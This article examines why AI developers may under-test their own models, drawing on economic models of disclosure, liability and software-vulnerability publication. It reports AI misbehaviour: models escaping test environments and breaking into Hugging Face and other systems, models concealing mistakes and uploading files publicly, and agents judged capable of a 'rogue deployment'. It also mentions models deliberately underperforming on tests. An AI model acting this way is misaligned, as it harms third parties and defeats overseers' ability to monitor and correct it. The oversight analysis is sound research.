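# Organizational incentives against discovering failures in one's own AI systems

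## What it takes to find a flaw in one's own AI system

Organizational incentives against discovering failures are pressures that lead a company to search less thoroughly than it could for faults in its own products. In AI, they mainly affect the developer, the company that trains a model and decides on its release. A developer can usually find its model's flaws sooner than anyone else, but finding them may also harm it. A bad test result can embarrass the company, help the other side in a lawsuit or delay a launch, and staff know this when they plan tests.

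A flaw here means a behavior, ability or weakness of an AI system that could cause harm and that its developer did not intend or does not know of. Some flaws are behaviors, such as inventing a figure when the real one is missing. Others are abilities, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks, which are dangerous even if nobody has yet asked the model to use them.

### How developers test their models

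A large AI model's behavior comes from training on enormous amounts of data rather than from code written line by line, so even the people who trained it have to test it to learn what it can and will do. Capability tests give the model set tasks, such as finding a security hole in a program, and score the results. In red-teaming, testers try to make the model fail. Monitoring means watching what the model does during training and in use, largely with automated filters. *How we measure alignment* (2026), from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes the company's own mix of fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, and the limits of each. For example, a fixed test reveals little if the model can recognize it as a test.

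Finding flaws can take a lot of work. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI reports that more than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, had access to successive versions of its earlier model GPT-4o for several months before launch. Results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out everything a model can do. A model that fails a task on one plain request may manage it with better instructions, more attempts or extra software tools. For this reason, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's abilities. After release, a developer may learn of a flaw from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press.

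Developers normally publish a system card with a new model, reporting the tests they ran and the flaws they know of. The larger developers also publish a safety framework, which sets out which test findings require which safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field to have sufficient safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability to have them during development as well. A test result can therefore cost the developer money and delay its work. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI placed a model at the Critical level for the first time, because of its hacking ability, and said the model required stronger safeguards.

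AI developers do most of this testing themselves. Even when a developer invites outsiders to help, it chooses the tests and supplies the staff time and computing power. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group drawn from the company's leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs, senior leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Anthropic (2023), the maker of Claude, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and since February 2026 has built it around published risk reports. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve a risk report if the decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, roughly the danger that the model adds to what other companies' models already pose. An independent third party must review the report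 if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the report significantly redacted. Since a change Anthropic made in April 2026, the Trust can also request outside review of risk reports. In ordinary cases, then, executives who are also responsible for the company's revenue make the final decision on a release.

### Six steps, and how a flaw gets lost

Getting from a flaw in a model to a decision about it takes six steps. Someone has to decide to look, look hard enough, recognize the flaw, write it down, and pass it up to a person with authority, who then has to act on it or tell others. Strictly speaking, discovery is complete once the person with authority knows. But the last step also affects discovery, because staff who expect nothing to come of a finding have less reason to look for the next one.

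In a hypothetical case, a developer is preparing a model for long office tasks that involve reading files, filling in spreadsheets and sending email. When a session runs for hours, the model summarizes the earlier part and continues from the summary. Nobody at the developer knows that summaries in Vietnamese occasionally omit a prohibition, such as an instruction to send nothing outside the company. After such an omission, the model may email the payroll file to an outside accountant whose address it found in an old thread.

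A team can first miss a flaw that appears only in long sessions in languages other than English when it plans its tests. Long sessions are expensive to run, so the team plans long ones in English and short ones in twelve languages. Both sets look thorough, and nobody thinks of combining them. OpenAI had a comparable gap in 2026, when an unreleased model got out of its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that monitoring was not running on that model. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires a new form of monitoring when it trains its most capable models, which uses about 20 percent more computing.

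Suppose a tester does add the Vietnamese sessions but has the budget for only 20. If the slip occurs in one long session out of 200, the tester will miss it about nine times in ten. A 95 percent chance of seeing it even once requires roughly 600 sessions. Real test programs have similar limits. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that some of its tests from its first year under its framework had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and said the delay had made them better. It lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

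Suppose the tester now has 600 sessions, three of which go wrong. The grading program checks whether the spreadsheet is correct, and it is. The reviewer who samples the transcripts does not read Vietnamese and assumes that an email to an accountant is part of the task. How a team builds a test affects what it can notice. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Singapore Consensus* that evaluations of an AI system's values can give very different results depending on simple aspects of the experimental design.

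A company may also be late to recognize a failure. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which its models had, among other things, concealed mistakes and uploaded files to public websites. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes them as behavior the company had observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, date the earliest to October, about eleven months before the disclosure. Either OpenAI noticed some of the incidents long after they happened, or the two accounts count differently.

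In the invented company, a contractor who does read Vietnamese notices the email and mentions it to an engineer over lunch. The engineer changes the test so that it repeats the prohibition every hour, and the sessions then show no violations. Neither of them opens a ticket, and two months later he has moved to another team.

If they do open a ticket, the finding still has to move up through the organization. A release review covers dozens of topics, and the person who compiles the summary gives this one a single line, "some loss of instructions in long non-English sessions." The line is accurate but omits the payroll file. Some developers give staff ways to bypass this kind of filtering. Fried and Sabin write that, under the procedure OpenAI announced with its six incidents, any employee may flag a suspected case for review by the safety and alignment teams, and an employee who favors disclosure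 but is overruled can take the matter to senior leadership. Anthropic has a channel through which staff can report possible breaches of its framework or ask about them informally. Both procedures depend on someone first recognizing that there is something to report.

The executive who reads the line takes it for a quality problem and leaves it for the next version. The model ships, and its system card reports good results in long sessions and good results in twelve languages. The rules that determine whether anyone outside would hear of such a finding are still new. OpenAI now aims to publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within twelve if they need a minor investigation, with longer for complex ones. But Kai Chen, a research lead at the company, told Fried and Sabin that there is no industry-wide framework with explicit disclosure standards.

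### Deliberate ignorance, neglect, inability and concealment

Nobody in the payroll story lied or chose to stay ignorant, but changing a few details would change the kind of failure. Suppose a product manager cuts the long Vietnamese sessions from the plan because a bad result would have to go into the system card. That is deliberate ignorance, which means choosing not to obtain information because having it would have unwelcome consequences. If nobody thought of the test, although a careful team would have, the failure is neglect. If the team wanted to run the test but had no Vietnamese speaker or couldn't spare a week, it lacked skill or time. If the executive understood exactly what had happened to the payroll file and left it out of the system card, the company concealed a flaw it had discovered.

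Deliberate ignorance means not looking because one prefers not to know. A team that is only short of time would run a test if someone offered it free, ready-made and with a translator, while a manager who prefers not to know would still turn it down.

The preference can be hard to spot, since it need not involve refusing anything. Kornhauser's essay on the possible meanings of deliberate ignorance distinguishes a direct decision not to know a fact from an indirect one, in which a person decides to learn a different fact instead. The product manager, for example, could spend the same money on 600 more sessions in English and produce a longer test report. Kornhauser also allows that a group can be deliberately ignorant. In a company, a director who would rather not know may set a deadline that leaves no room for the test, and a tester lower down then truthfully reports a lack of time.

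It is hard for an outsider to tell why the monitoring at OpenAI was missing. Pachocki's explanation is that the company underestimated the model, which would be an error of judgment. Monitoring that takes a fifth more computing power also gives a company a reason to judge a model harmless enough to go without it. But wanting to save money on a check is different from fearing what it would find, and nothing on the public record indicates that anyone at OpenAI had that fear.

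The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. More testers and computing power help a team that lacks time, and a better checklist helps against neglect. Neither helps much when a manager would rather not have the result. In that case, the consequences of knowing have to change. Concealment matters here mainly because people who expect to want to hide a finding may avoid looking for it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that pressure to publish information about internal governance could discourage developers from examining their own practices too closely, because they would have to disclose unfavorable findings.

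### What only the developer can see

Outsiders find many flaws, and they are better placed than the developer to find some of them. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) estimates that about a billion people use general-purpose AI systems, in far more languages than a company's test team is likely to speak fluently. A Vietnamese bookkeeper might well be the first to notice the payroll email. But she would notice it after release, in her own files, and could not tell whether it happened once or ten thousand times. The developer has the logs, the earlier versions of the model, the versions without safeguards and the training records, and it can rerun a session 600 times if it chooses to pay for that.

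Internal use of models widens the gap. Charnock and colleagues describe how developers rely on highly capable models for research and engineering, for producing training data and for evaluating other models, sometimes before the public has access to them. A flaw in such a model can carry over into its successors. It can also do harm without the model being released, as happened in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities. The time for catching a flaw before internal use begins can be short. Charnock and colleagues cite a 24-hour window of stress-testing before Anthropic deployed Claude Mythos Preview widely among its staff.

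For most of these models, only the developer's own staff can look for flaws. In the spring of 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls that access unprecedented and concludes that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment," a set of agents running without human knowledge. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, a METR staff member, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. His result suggests that developers' advantage comes more from access than from greater skill. Such access is still rare, and OpenAI announced its first embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within the company, only in November 2026, in *Our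 first phase of embedded assessments*.

### Tests that nobody ran

A system card lists the tests that a developer ran. It seldom lists tests that someone proposed and a manager dropped, and it cannot list tests that nobody thought of. If it doesn't mention long sessions in Vietnamese, for example, a reader can't tell whether the developer neglected to test them, ran out of time, or chose not to know. The company's own files may not explain the omission either, because leaving a test out of a plan rarely requires anyone's written approval.

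Even basic facts about who does the testing can be disputed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI says the team still exists.

Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders may be unable to verify what a developer reports about its internal models. But they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because California law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing risk, and regulators can later check a company's safety claims against it. This argument is stronger for false statements than for missing tests, because a report can be accurate and still leave out the most important question. Developers occasionally fill such gaps themselves, as Anthropic did with its missing elicitation techniques,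 but then the public depends on the company's willingness to go back and check.

The evidence on this subject is mostly indirect. Economic theory can show when a firm gains by not testing, but not whether any particular firm has avoided testing for that reason. Courts have forced some companies to hand over internal records, which cover only what employees wrote down at companies that faced lawsuits. Current and former staff can describe a test that their managers turned down, though few speak up and those who do are often in conflict with their employer. Hospitals and software makers have a much longer record of how people look for errors and report them, but it is hard to judge how closely a hospital ward or a software team resembles an AI developer.

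## Why a firm may profit from not testing its own product

A company that skips a test saves the cost of running it. It may also avoid lost sales, damages or fines that a bad result would have brought. Economists have studied both motives, mostly in cases involving ordinary consumer products and crimes by employees.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) compares how much a firm would pay to learn about its own product if it had to publish whatever it learned and if it could choose whether to publish. Each firm sells a different product, which causes an expected harm h per unit. At first, the firm and its buyers know only how likely each value of h is. The firm can learn h exactly by paying for a test, whose cost k varies from firm to firm. Buyers can see neither a firm's k nor whether it has tested.

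A buyer purchases one unit if it is worth at least its price to them plus the harm they expect to suffer. The more harm buyers expect, the less the firm can earn. Let π(h) be the firm's highest possible profit when buyers believe the harm is h, and let E denote an average over the possible values. We first assume that the firm owes no compensation for harm.

Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests has to publish h and earns π(h), which averages E[π(h)]. A firm that doesn't test earns π(E[h]), because buyers assume average harm. They have no reason to assume worse, since a firm that knew more would have had to publish it. A test is therefore worth

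E[π(h)] − π(E[h]).

Polinsky and Shavell prove that this amount is positive, essentially because a firm that knows h can set a better price. The firm tests if k does not exceed this amount.

Under voluntary disclosure, the firm publishes good results and withholds bad ones. Buyers then expect a level of harm E[h|N] from any firm that publishes nothing, where h is the product's harm and N stands for nondisclosure. A result is good if h is below that level. Publishing a good result raises profit from π(E[h|N]) to π(h), while withholding a bad one leaves profit unchanged. The value of a test is the average gain from a good result multiplied by the chance of getting one. This value is always higher than under mandatory disclosure, because a firm that tests can hide a bad result and a firm that doesn't test earns less when buyers suspect it of hiding something.

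This makes precise the worry that disclosure rules can discourage companies from examining themselves. It also implies that a firm free to choose what it publishes will prefer tests with a fair chance of favorable results.

### Why silence does not give the firm away

As Polinsky and Shavell recount, the economist Sanford Grossman showed in 1981 that when every seller knows the quality of its own goods, buyers can infer that a silent seller's goods are poor. The best of the silent sellers gains by disclosing its quality, then the next best does, and this continues until only the worst stays silent. Economists call this process unraveling.

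Unraveling stops if some firms don't know how harmful their products are. The silent firms then include both untested firms, whose products do only average harm, and firms hiding a bad result. Buyers cannot tell them apart, so they expect a level of harm in between, which benefits the firms hiding bad results. An untested firm would like to prove that it has no test results, but Polinsky and Shavell assume that no private auditor could certify this. They assume that a government can find out, since it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath, and they acknowledge some tension between the two assumptions.

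The protection also depends on testing being costly. *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) assumes that testing is free. According to Polinsky and Shavell (2006), every firm then tests and publishes everything, even when it has a choice, because buyers would take silence for a bad result when no firm has an excuse for ignorance.

An AI developer that leaves a famous coding benchmark out of its system card may arouse suspicion, because everyone knows it is easy to run, but leaving out a test of 600 long sessions in Vietnamese arouses none. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026), which reports an experiment on AI markets with hidden quality, notes that unraveling is often incomplete in practice and that suppliers can highlight favorable benchmarks while underreporting safety risks.

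### A worked example

Suppose that buyers value a product at anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally common, and that production is free. The product does either no harm or a harm of 40, with equal chance. All amounts are per potential buyer. If buyers expect a harm of h, the best price is (100 − h)/2. A fraction (100 − h)/200 of them will buy, so

π(h) = (100 − h)²/400.

A firm earns 25 if buyers know its product is harmless, 9 if they know the harm is 40, and 16 if they expect the average harm of 20. Testing costs half the firms 3 and the other half 20.

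When a firm must disclose its test results, it earns either 25 or 9 if it tests, for an average of 17, and 16 if it doesn't. Testing therefore raises its expected earnings by only 1, so no firm will test if the test costs more than that.

Suppose that under voluntary disclosure, the cheap testers test and publish only good results. Half of all firms are then silent because they never tested, and a quarter because they found harm. Two-thirds of silent firms are therefore untested, so buyers expect a harm of (2/3 × 20) + (1/3 × 40), or about 26.7, and a silent firm earns about 13.4. A test has an even chance of raising the firm's earnings to 25, so it is worth about 5.8. That is more than the 3 a test costs the cheap testers but less than the 20 it costs the others, so only the cheap testers test, as assumed.

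A firm that finds harm earns 13.4 by keeping quiet and would earn only 9 by publishing. Its silence lowers untested firms' earnings from 16 to 13.4, because buyers can't tell the two apart. Keeping quiet becomes less profitable as testing becomes more common, because buyers have more reason to suspect that a silent firm is hiding harm. If nine firms in ten could test at a cost of 3, buyers would expect a harm of about 36 from a silent firm, which would then earn only about 10.

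More testing does not automatically leave society better off. Welfare here means what the product is worth to those who buy it, minus the harm and the cost of testing. Under mandatory disclosure, two buyers in five purchase an untested product. It is worth 80 to them on average and does an average harm of 20, so welfare is 0.4 × 60 = 24. Under voluntary disclosure, there are three groups of firms:

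| Firm | Share of firms | Harm buyers expect | Actual harm | Welfare before testing costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested, found no harm, published | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 37.5 |
| Tested, found harm, silent | 1/4 | 26.7 | 40 | 15.3 |
| Untested, silent | 1/2 | 26.7 | 20 on average | 22.6 |

The average is 24.5. Half the firms spend 3 on a test, which lowers the average by 1.5 to 23. Voluntary disclosure leads to slightly better purchases overall, but the tests cost more than the improvement is worth. Even if the product sold at cost, knowing h would add only 2 to welfare, because a test result can change who buys the product but can't make it safer.

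With other numbers, voluntary disclosure is better. In one of Polinsky and Shavell's examples, nine in ten buyers value the product at 5 and the rest value it at 7. The harm it causes is 4 with probability 1/4 and 6 with probability 3/4. Under mandatory disclosure, no firm tests and only the buyers who value the product at 7 purchase it, so welfare is 0.15. Under voluntary disclosure, some firms test, and when the harm turns out to be 4 the other buyers purchase too, which raises welfare to 0.163. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition for when each rule is better. In an earlier model of Shavell's, mandatory disclosure was always better, because he assumed that sellers capture the whole benefit of their product and therefore have the right incentive to test it.

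Under either rule, though, a firm would accept a free test, because even a test worth 1 is worth having at no cost. The analysis therefore explains why firms test too little, but not why a manager would turn down a test that someone else had paid for. A manager would have reason to do that only if knowing the result were itself a disadvantage.

### When the firm must pay for harm

Under the negligence rule, a firm pays for harm only if it took less care in making the product than the law requires. Polinsky and Shavell show that firms will take the required care to avoid liability. Buyers then bear the harm as before, and all the earlier results still hold. But in their analysis the firm chooses its level of care before it learns h, so no one can use a test result to argue that the firm should have done more. Real courts can treat such knowledge differently.

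Under strict liability, a firm pays for all harm however careful it was. Buyers know they will be compensated and stop caring about h, so it makes no difference whether the firm publishes its results. The firm still benefits somewhat from knowing h, because it can then set its price to match its real costs. In the worked example it again earns 25, 9 or 16, and a test is again worth 1. If the firm can respond to the harm only by changing its price, strict liability is not enough to make it run a test that costs 3.

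Buyers may also learn about a product's safety from its price. Daughety and Reinganum (2006), in *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, study a firm that can either disclose how safe its product is, at a cost, or let buyers infer it from the price. They find that the choice between mandatory disclosure and reliance on liability depends on how much of the harm the firm has to pay for. The firm in their model already knows how safe its product is, so the model doesn't cover the decision whether to find out.

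### When looking raises the fine

Legal scholars found a stronger reason not to look when they studied companies that are liable for their employees' crimes. The idea goes back to Arlen's *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), and Arlen and Kraakman's *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997) builds on it. Monitoring employees lowers a company's fines by deterring some offences, but it also raises them by making the government more likely to learn of the offences that still occur.

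Suppose employees commit ten offences a year, the government catches 10 percent of them, and the company pays $1 million for each one caught. Its expected fines are $1 million a year. With monitoring, employees commit only six offences, but the government catches half of them, so expected fines rise to $3 million. Even if monitoring is free, the company saves $2 million by not doing it. Raising the fine to $10 million per offence increases that saving to $20 million. Monitoring would reduce the company's fines only if it cut offences to below two a year.

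Companies may monitor too little even when monitoring lowers their fines. In another of Arlen and Kraakman's examples, monitoring cuts offences from five to two and raises the chance of detecting each one from one in five to one in three. Expected fines fall only from one fine to two-thirds of a fine. If the fine is set at three times the harm, to make up for the two in three offences that go undetected, the company saves an amount equal to the harm from one offence, while society avoids the harm from three.

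The argument holds only if the government might obtain what the company finds. Arlen and Kraakman point out that US prosecutors can subpoena a company's records and that a company has no right to withhold them on grounds of self-incrimination. They cite the case of the investment firm Princeton Newport, in which the government used the firm's own trading records and taped calls as evidence of alleged wrongdoing. A brokerage deciding whether to record its brokers' calls has to consider that the tapes may be used against it.

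Arlen and Kraakman propose making the penalty depend partly on whether the company monitored for offences. If a company that monitors properly escapes liability or pays much less, monitoring no longer raises its expected fines. A court then has to judge what proper monitoring is, and it may set the standard too low or too high. They think even a poorly defined duty to monitor would produce some monitoring, whereas strict liability may produce none. They still prefer strict liability for encouraging measures that make offences harder to commit without making them easier to detect, because the company knows best which measures will work. They therefore favor high penalties with reductions for companies that monitor and report, which is the principle behind rewards for self-audit.

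### How AI changes the calculation

Testing an AI model is a little like monitoring staff, since both may create a record that others can use. Unlike staff misconduct, a flaw can't be deterred by the threat of detection, so the benefit of testing has to come from fixing what it finds. Neither analysis was designed for AI, and the differences don't all support the same conclusion.

Testing is more attractive when a firm can repair what it finds. Suppose that a firm in the worked example can remove a harm of 40 for 4 and prove that it has done so. A firm that tests now earns 25 or 21, an average of 23, compared with 16 without a test. The test is worth 7, so firms that can test cheaply do so even when they must publish the result. They would also publish voluntarily, because repairing the product earns more than hiding the harm. Welfare rises from 24 to about 28. Many AI flaws can be repaired,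 so this greatly affects how much weight to give Polinsky and Shavell's result. In the invented case of the lost prohibition, a developer might only need to carry the user's instructions forward separately from the summary. A dangerous ability to break into networks is much harder to remove, and the remedy is usually a set of expensive safeguards.

A firm has less reason to test for harms that fall on third parties. The employees whose salaries leak are not the developer's customers, and neither are the victims of a cyberattack carried out with a model's help. If buyers don't suffer the harm and the firm isn't liable for it, the firm earns 25 whatever its product does. A test is then worth nothing to the firm, even when a repair would cost only 4. Strict liability toward the victims would make the test worth 7 again.

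That remedy weakens when damages exceed what the firm can pay. If the firm can pay only 10 of the 40, an untested product leaves it with an expected liability of 5 and a profit of about 22.6. Testing and repairing would bring in 23, so the test is worth only about 0.4 to the firm. Limited assets also reduce a firm's fear of what a test might reveal, because a bankrupt company cannot pay a larger fine, but this does little to encourage testing if the firm has almost nothing to gain from it. The worst outcomes that AI developers test for, such as help with biological weapons, could easily cause more damage than any company could pay for.

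A test can also reveal facts that oblige someone to act. A regulator may intervene, or the developer's own safety framework may require delay or new safeguards. Suppose this costs the firm D whenever a test finds harm, even if the firm repairs it. The test has an even chance of finding harm, so its value falls from 7 to 7 − D/2. The firms that can test cheaply stop testing once D exceeds 8. If D exceeds 14, a firm would refuse even a free test, which is deliberate ignorance in the strict sense.

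The effect depends on what happens to firms that don't test. If untested products faced the same delay and safeguards as products known to be harmful, a firm would incur D for certain without testing but only half the time with it, so the value of the test would rise to 7 + D/2. A rule that makes developers treat untested models as dangerous therefore encourages testing, while requiring the same safeguards only after a bad result discourages it. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) saw liability as a basic obstacle to sharing information about risks and suggested safe harbors, which would in effect lower D.

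AI developers also have less reason to test than the firms in Polinsky and Shavell's model, because they can learn from each other's results. In the model, each firm has its own product, so one firm's results reveal nothing about another's. The 2006 version explains that if all firms sold the same product, each would be tempted to let others pay for the testing. AI models are not identical, but developers train them in similar ways, so when one company publishes a weakness, its competitors can learn where to look in their own models.

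### Formal models of AI testing

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer that can release an AI system to everyone at once or first beta test it with a limited group to learn how much harm it does. In the model, each additional user slightly harms every household, for example by adding to fraud or political polarization. The developer receives the price users pay but bears the harm only to the extent that it is exposed.

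Without outside intervention, the developer holds its product back for testing only if its own share of the expected harm exceeds the price, whereas someone who cared about the whole population would do so once the total expected harm exceeded the price. In a population of a million, a developer that suffers as much as a single household would therefore skip the test until the total expected harm from one more user was about a million times what that user paid, and a developer that suffers none of the harm would never test.

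Making the developer pay damages equal to the actual harm would solve the problem if the developer agreed with society about the risks. But Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers tend to be optimistic. An optimistic developer expects to pay little and releases its system too readily. Damages also deter less when they can't exceed what the developer earned from sales. A tax based on expected harm does no better, because it would have to correct for the developer's private beliefs, and a developer could pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues prefer that a regulator decide first whether the system needs a limited trial, and then whether the results justify a wider release.

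That conclusion depends on the model's details. In the abstract of an earlier version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was sufficient. They favored combining mandatory testing with liability, which came close to the best outcome when testing was cheap. The 2026 version also assumes that everyone sees the results of a trial. It shows why a developer might release a system without testing it, but it does not cover a developer that tests privately and does not disclose a bad result, or one that avoids testing because of how a regulator would respond to the result.

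Two recent papers model investment in safety generally, so they offer only indirect evidence about testing. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. In this model, a weak safety requirement that applies only to the second company can make the final product less safe than no requirement at all. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) adds competition and bargaining between the companies. It does not find this effect and attributes the earlier result to the simplicity of the earlier model. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) calls for more use of game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, but mainly because an AI system might recognize a test and deliberately do badly on it.

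A developer chooses which test to run as well as whether to test, but most of these models include only the second choice. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) analyze a seller that doesn't know its product's quality and can pay for a test it chooses. They conclude that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market, and that a planner concerned with everyone's welfare could improve welfare by raising the passing standard. A regulator that orders a test therefore has to specify how demanding it should be, and companies may do no more than the rules require. For example, Polinsky and Shavell note that US rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for anyone heavier.

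## Embarrassment and the cost of publishing one's own flaws

A developer can lose standing over a flaw even if no customer leaves and no court gets involved. In the invented payroll case, suppose the developer runs its 600 long sessions in Vietnamese, finds three in which the model forgot an instruction, and reports them in its system card. A rival that has never run such a test has nothing to report, so a journalist who compares the two system cards will find failures in only the first developer's, even if the rival's model is worse. Hospital wards that report many errors can look worse than wards that report few for the same reason.

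The effect carries over to the next budget. The manager who paid for the Vietnamese sessions has spent a week answering the press office's questions, while a colleague who spent the same money on English sessions has a clean result. Even if nobody forbids riskier tests, staff can start proposing ones that will probably turn out well. In the economic model above, embarrassment would add to D, the cost to the firm when a test finds harm.

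There is almost no data on how much it hurts AI developers to publish flaws in their own systems. There is more on software companies, because outsiders have been publishing flaws in their products for decades.

### What publicity costs software companies

Researchers have used event studies to estimate how much a software company loses when its product is announced to have a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use. These studies compare the company's share price just after the announcement with the price that movements in the wider market would predict. In one sample from around the turn of the century, software vendors lost about 0.6 percent of their market value on average, or some $860 million per announcement. Losses were larger when the flaw was severe, when it could expose confidential information, and when the vendor had no patch ready to fix it.

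A vendor's share price fell no more when an outsider had found the flaw than when the vendor had found it, so investors don't reward a company for looking. Looking can still help the company, because finding a flaw first gives it time to prepare a patch. The average loss is also too small to distinguish from ordinary daily movements in a share price, so a manager who fears bad publicity may be more worried about headlines than about shareholders.

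Publicity also affects how quickly vendors repair a flaw. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) estimated that publishing a vulnerability made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Such estimates are difficult because the flaws that become public differ from those that stay private. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response* (2016) reanalyzed data that the team had made available and found that, in the raw figures, published flaws stayed unpatched for longer. The blog's explanation is that people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors fix those first.

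Shape of Code's reanalysis concluded that, after allowing for severity, vendors took about 35 percent longer to patch privately reported flaws. This is doubtful because the model estimates the rate at which patches appear, so its positive figure for private reports would normally mean faster patching, as in the raw data. The model also explained little of the variation. The reanalysis therefore gives little support to Arora and colleagues' result, but is too weak to overturn it.

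### Publication deadlines

Security researchers had to argue for a long time before publishing flaws became normal. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes how researchers in the late 1980s and 1990s shared vulnerabilities through mailing lists and online magazines, despite industry pressure and sometimes legal threats. Academic papers describing attacks, once controversial, are now common. The argument for publishing is that a flaw remains in the product whether or not anyone publishes it, and that other designers can learn from it only if someone does. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor privately and publishes after a delay. Many companies now also pay outsiders who report flaws.

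Coordinated disclosure originally let the vendor choose when a flaw was made public. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, says its researchers worked this way for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. The team now gives a vendor 90 days, plus up to 14 more if a patch is about to appear, and then publishes the technical details whether or not a patch exists. By July 2025, it had counted 2,131 vulnerabilities under this rule, and vendors had fixed 95.5 percent of them in time.

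Fixes have also become faster. Schneier's *Vendors are Fixing Security Flaws Faster* reports that, by the team's figures, vendors took an average of 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Only one flaw missed its deadline in 2021, although 14 percent needed the grace period. Schoen (2022) counts 376 reports between 2019 and 2021, 60 of them about Google's own products.

Under a disclosure deadline, a vendor can't leave a flaw both unrepaired and secret. It can only choose whether to release the patch before or after the flaw becomes public. According to Google Project Zero, one vendor's response time improved by 40 percent over seven years, and another began issuing security updates twice as often. The team also publishes the details when a vendor declines to fix a reported flaw, and it says vendors have since become much better at judging which reports matter.

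These figures come from Google's assessment of its own policy and include no comparison group of vendors without deadlines, so patching may have sped up partly for other reasons. Google Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without deadlines, so part of the improvement may come from delaying fixes for other flaws.

Willis (2025) announced that, from July 2025, Project Zero would publish the vendor, the product and the deadline's expiry date within about a week of reporting a vulnerability. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* list was still running in November 2026, and its latest entries included several reports that Apple had received on a single day. When a company appears on the list this often, one more entry probably embarrasses it very little. A company also has much less reason to fear looking worse than an unexamined rival when the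 same outsiders examine all the large vendors.

All of this evidence concerns what companies and investors do after someone finds a flaw. It doesn't include the tests that vendors chose not to run, so it can't show whether fear of publicity makes them search less. For example, a vendor could patch every reported flaw within a week and still have cut its own testing team in half.

The prospect of embarrassment could either encourage or discourage a vendor from looking for its own flaws. Suppose that a published flaw does $4 million of damage to a vendor's reputation if a patch is ready and $10 million if not. A vendor that finds the flaw and has to publish it loses $4 million. A vendor that doesn't look loses $10 million if an outsider finds and publishes the flaw, and nothing otherwise. Leaving aside the cost of the search and the harm to users, looking is better for the vendor's reputation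 only if an outsider has more than a 40 percent chance of finding and publishing the flaw. If the vendor could repair the flaw without publishing it, looking would protect its reputation whatever the outsider's chance.

Outsiders search popular phones and browsers constantly, so the chance that one of them will find a given flaw may well be high. Disclosure deadlines then give the vendor a further reason to search, because it can no longer count on an outsider's silence. The chance is much lower for a flaw in an AI model that only the developer's staff can use.

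### How the incidents of summer 2026 came to light

In 2026, AI agents running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta left their test environments during tests of their hacking ability and entered or used systems that belonged to others. The public learned of these incidents within about three weeks, but the companies had discovered them in quite different ways.

| Incident | Who noticed it | Who first made it public |
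|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Hugging Face, July 16 |
| Anthropic models at three organizations | Anthropic, in a review of old test runs | Anthropic, July 30 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic models in UK government tests | UK AI Security Institute | The institute, August 4 |
| OpenAI models in tests by Irregular, a security company | Irregular | OpenAI, August 4 |
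| Meta model in tests by Irregular | Unclear | *The Information*, August 5 |

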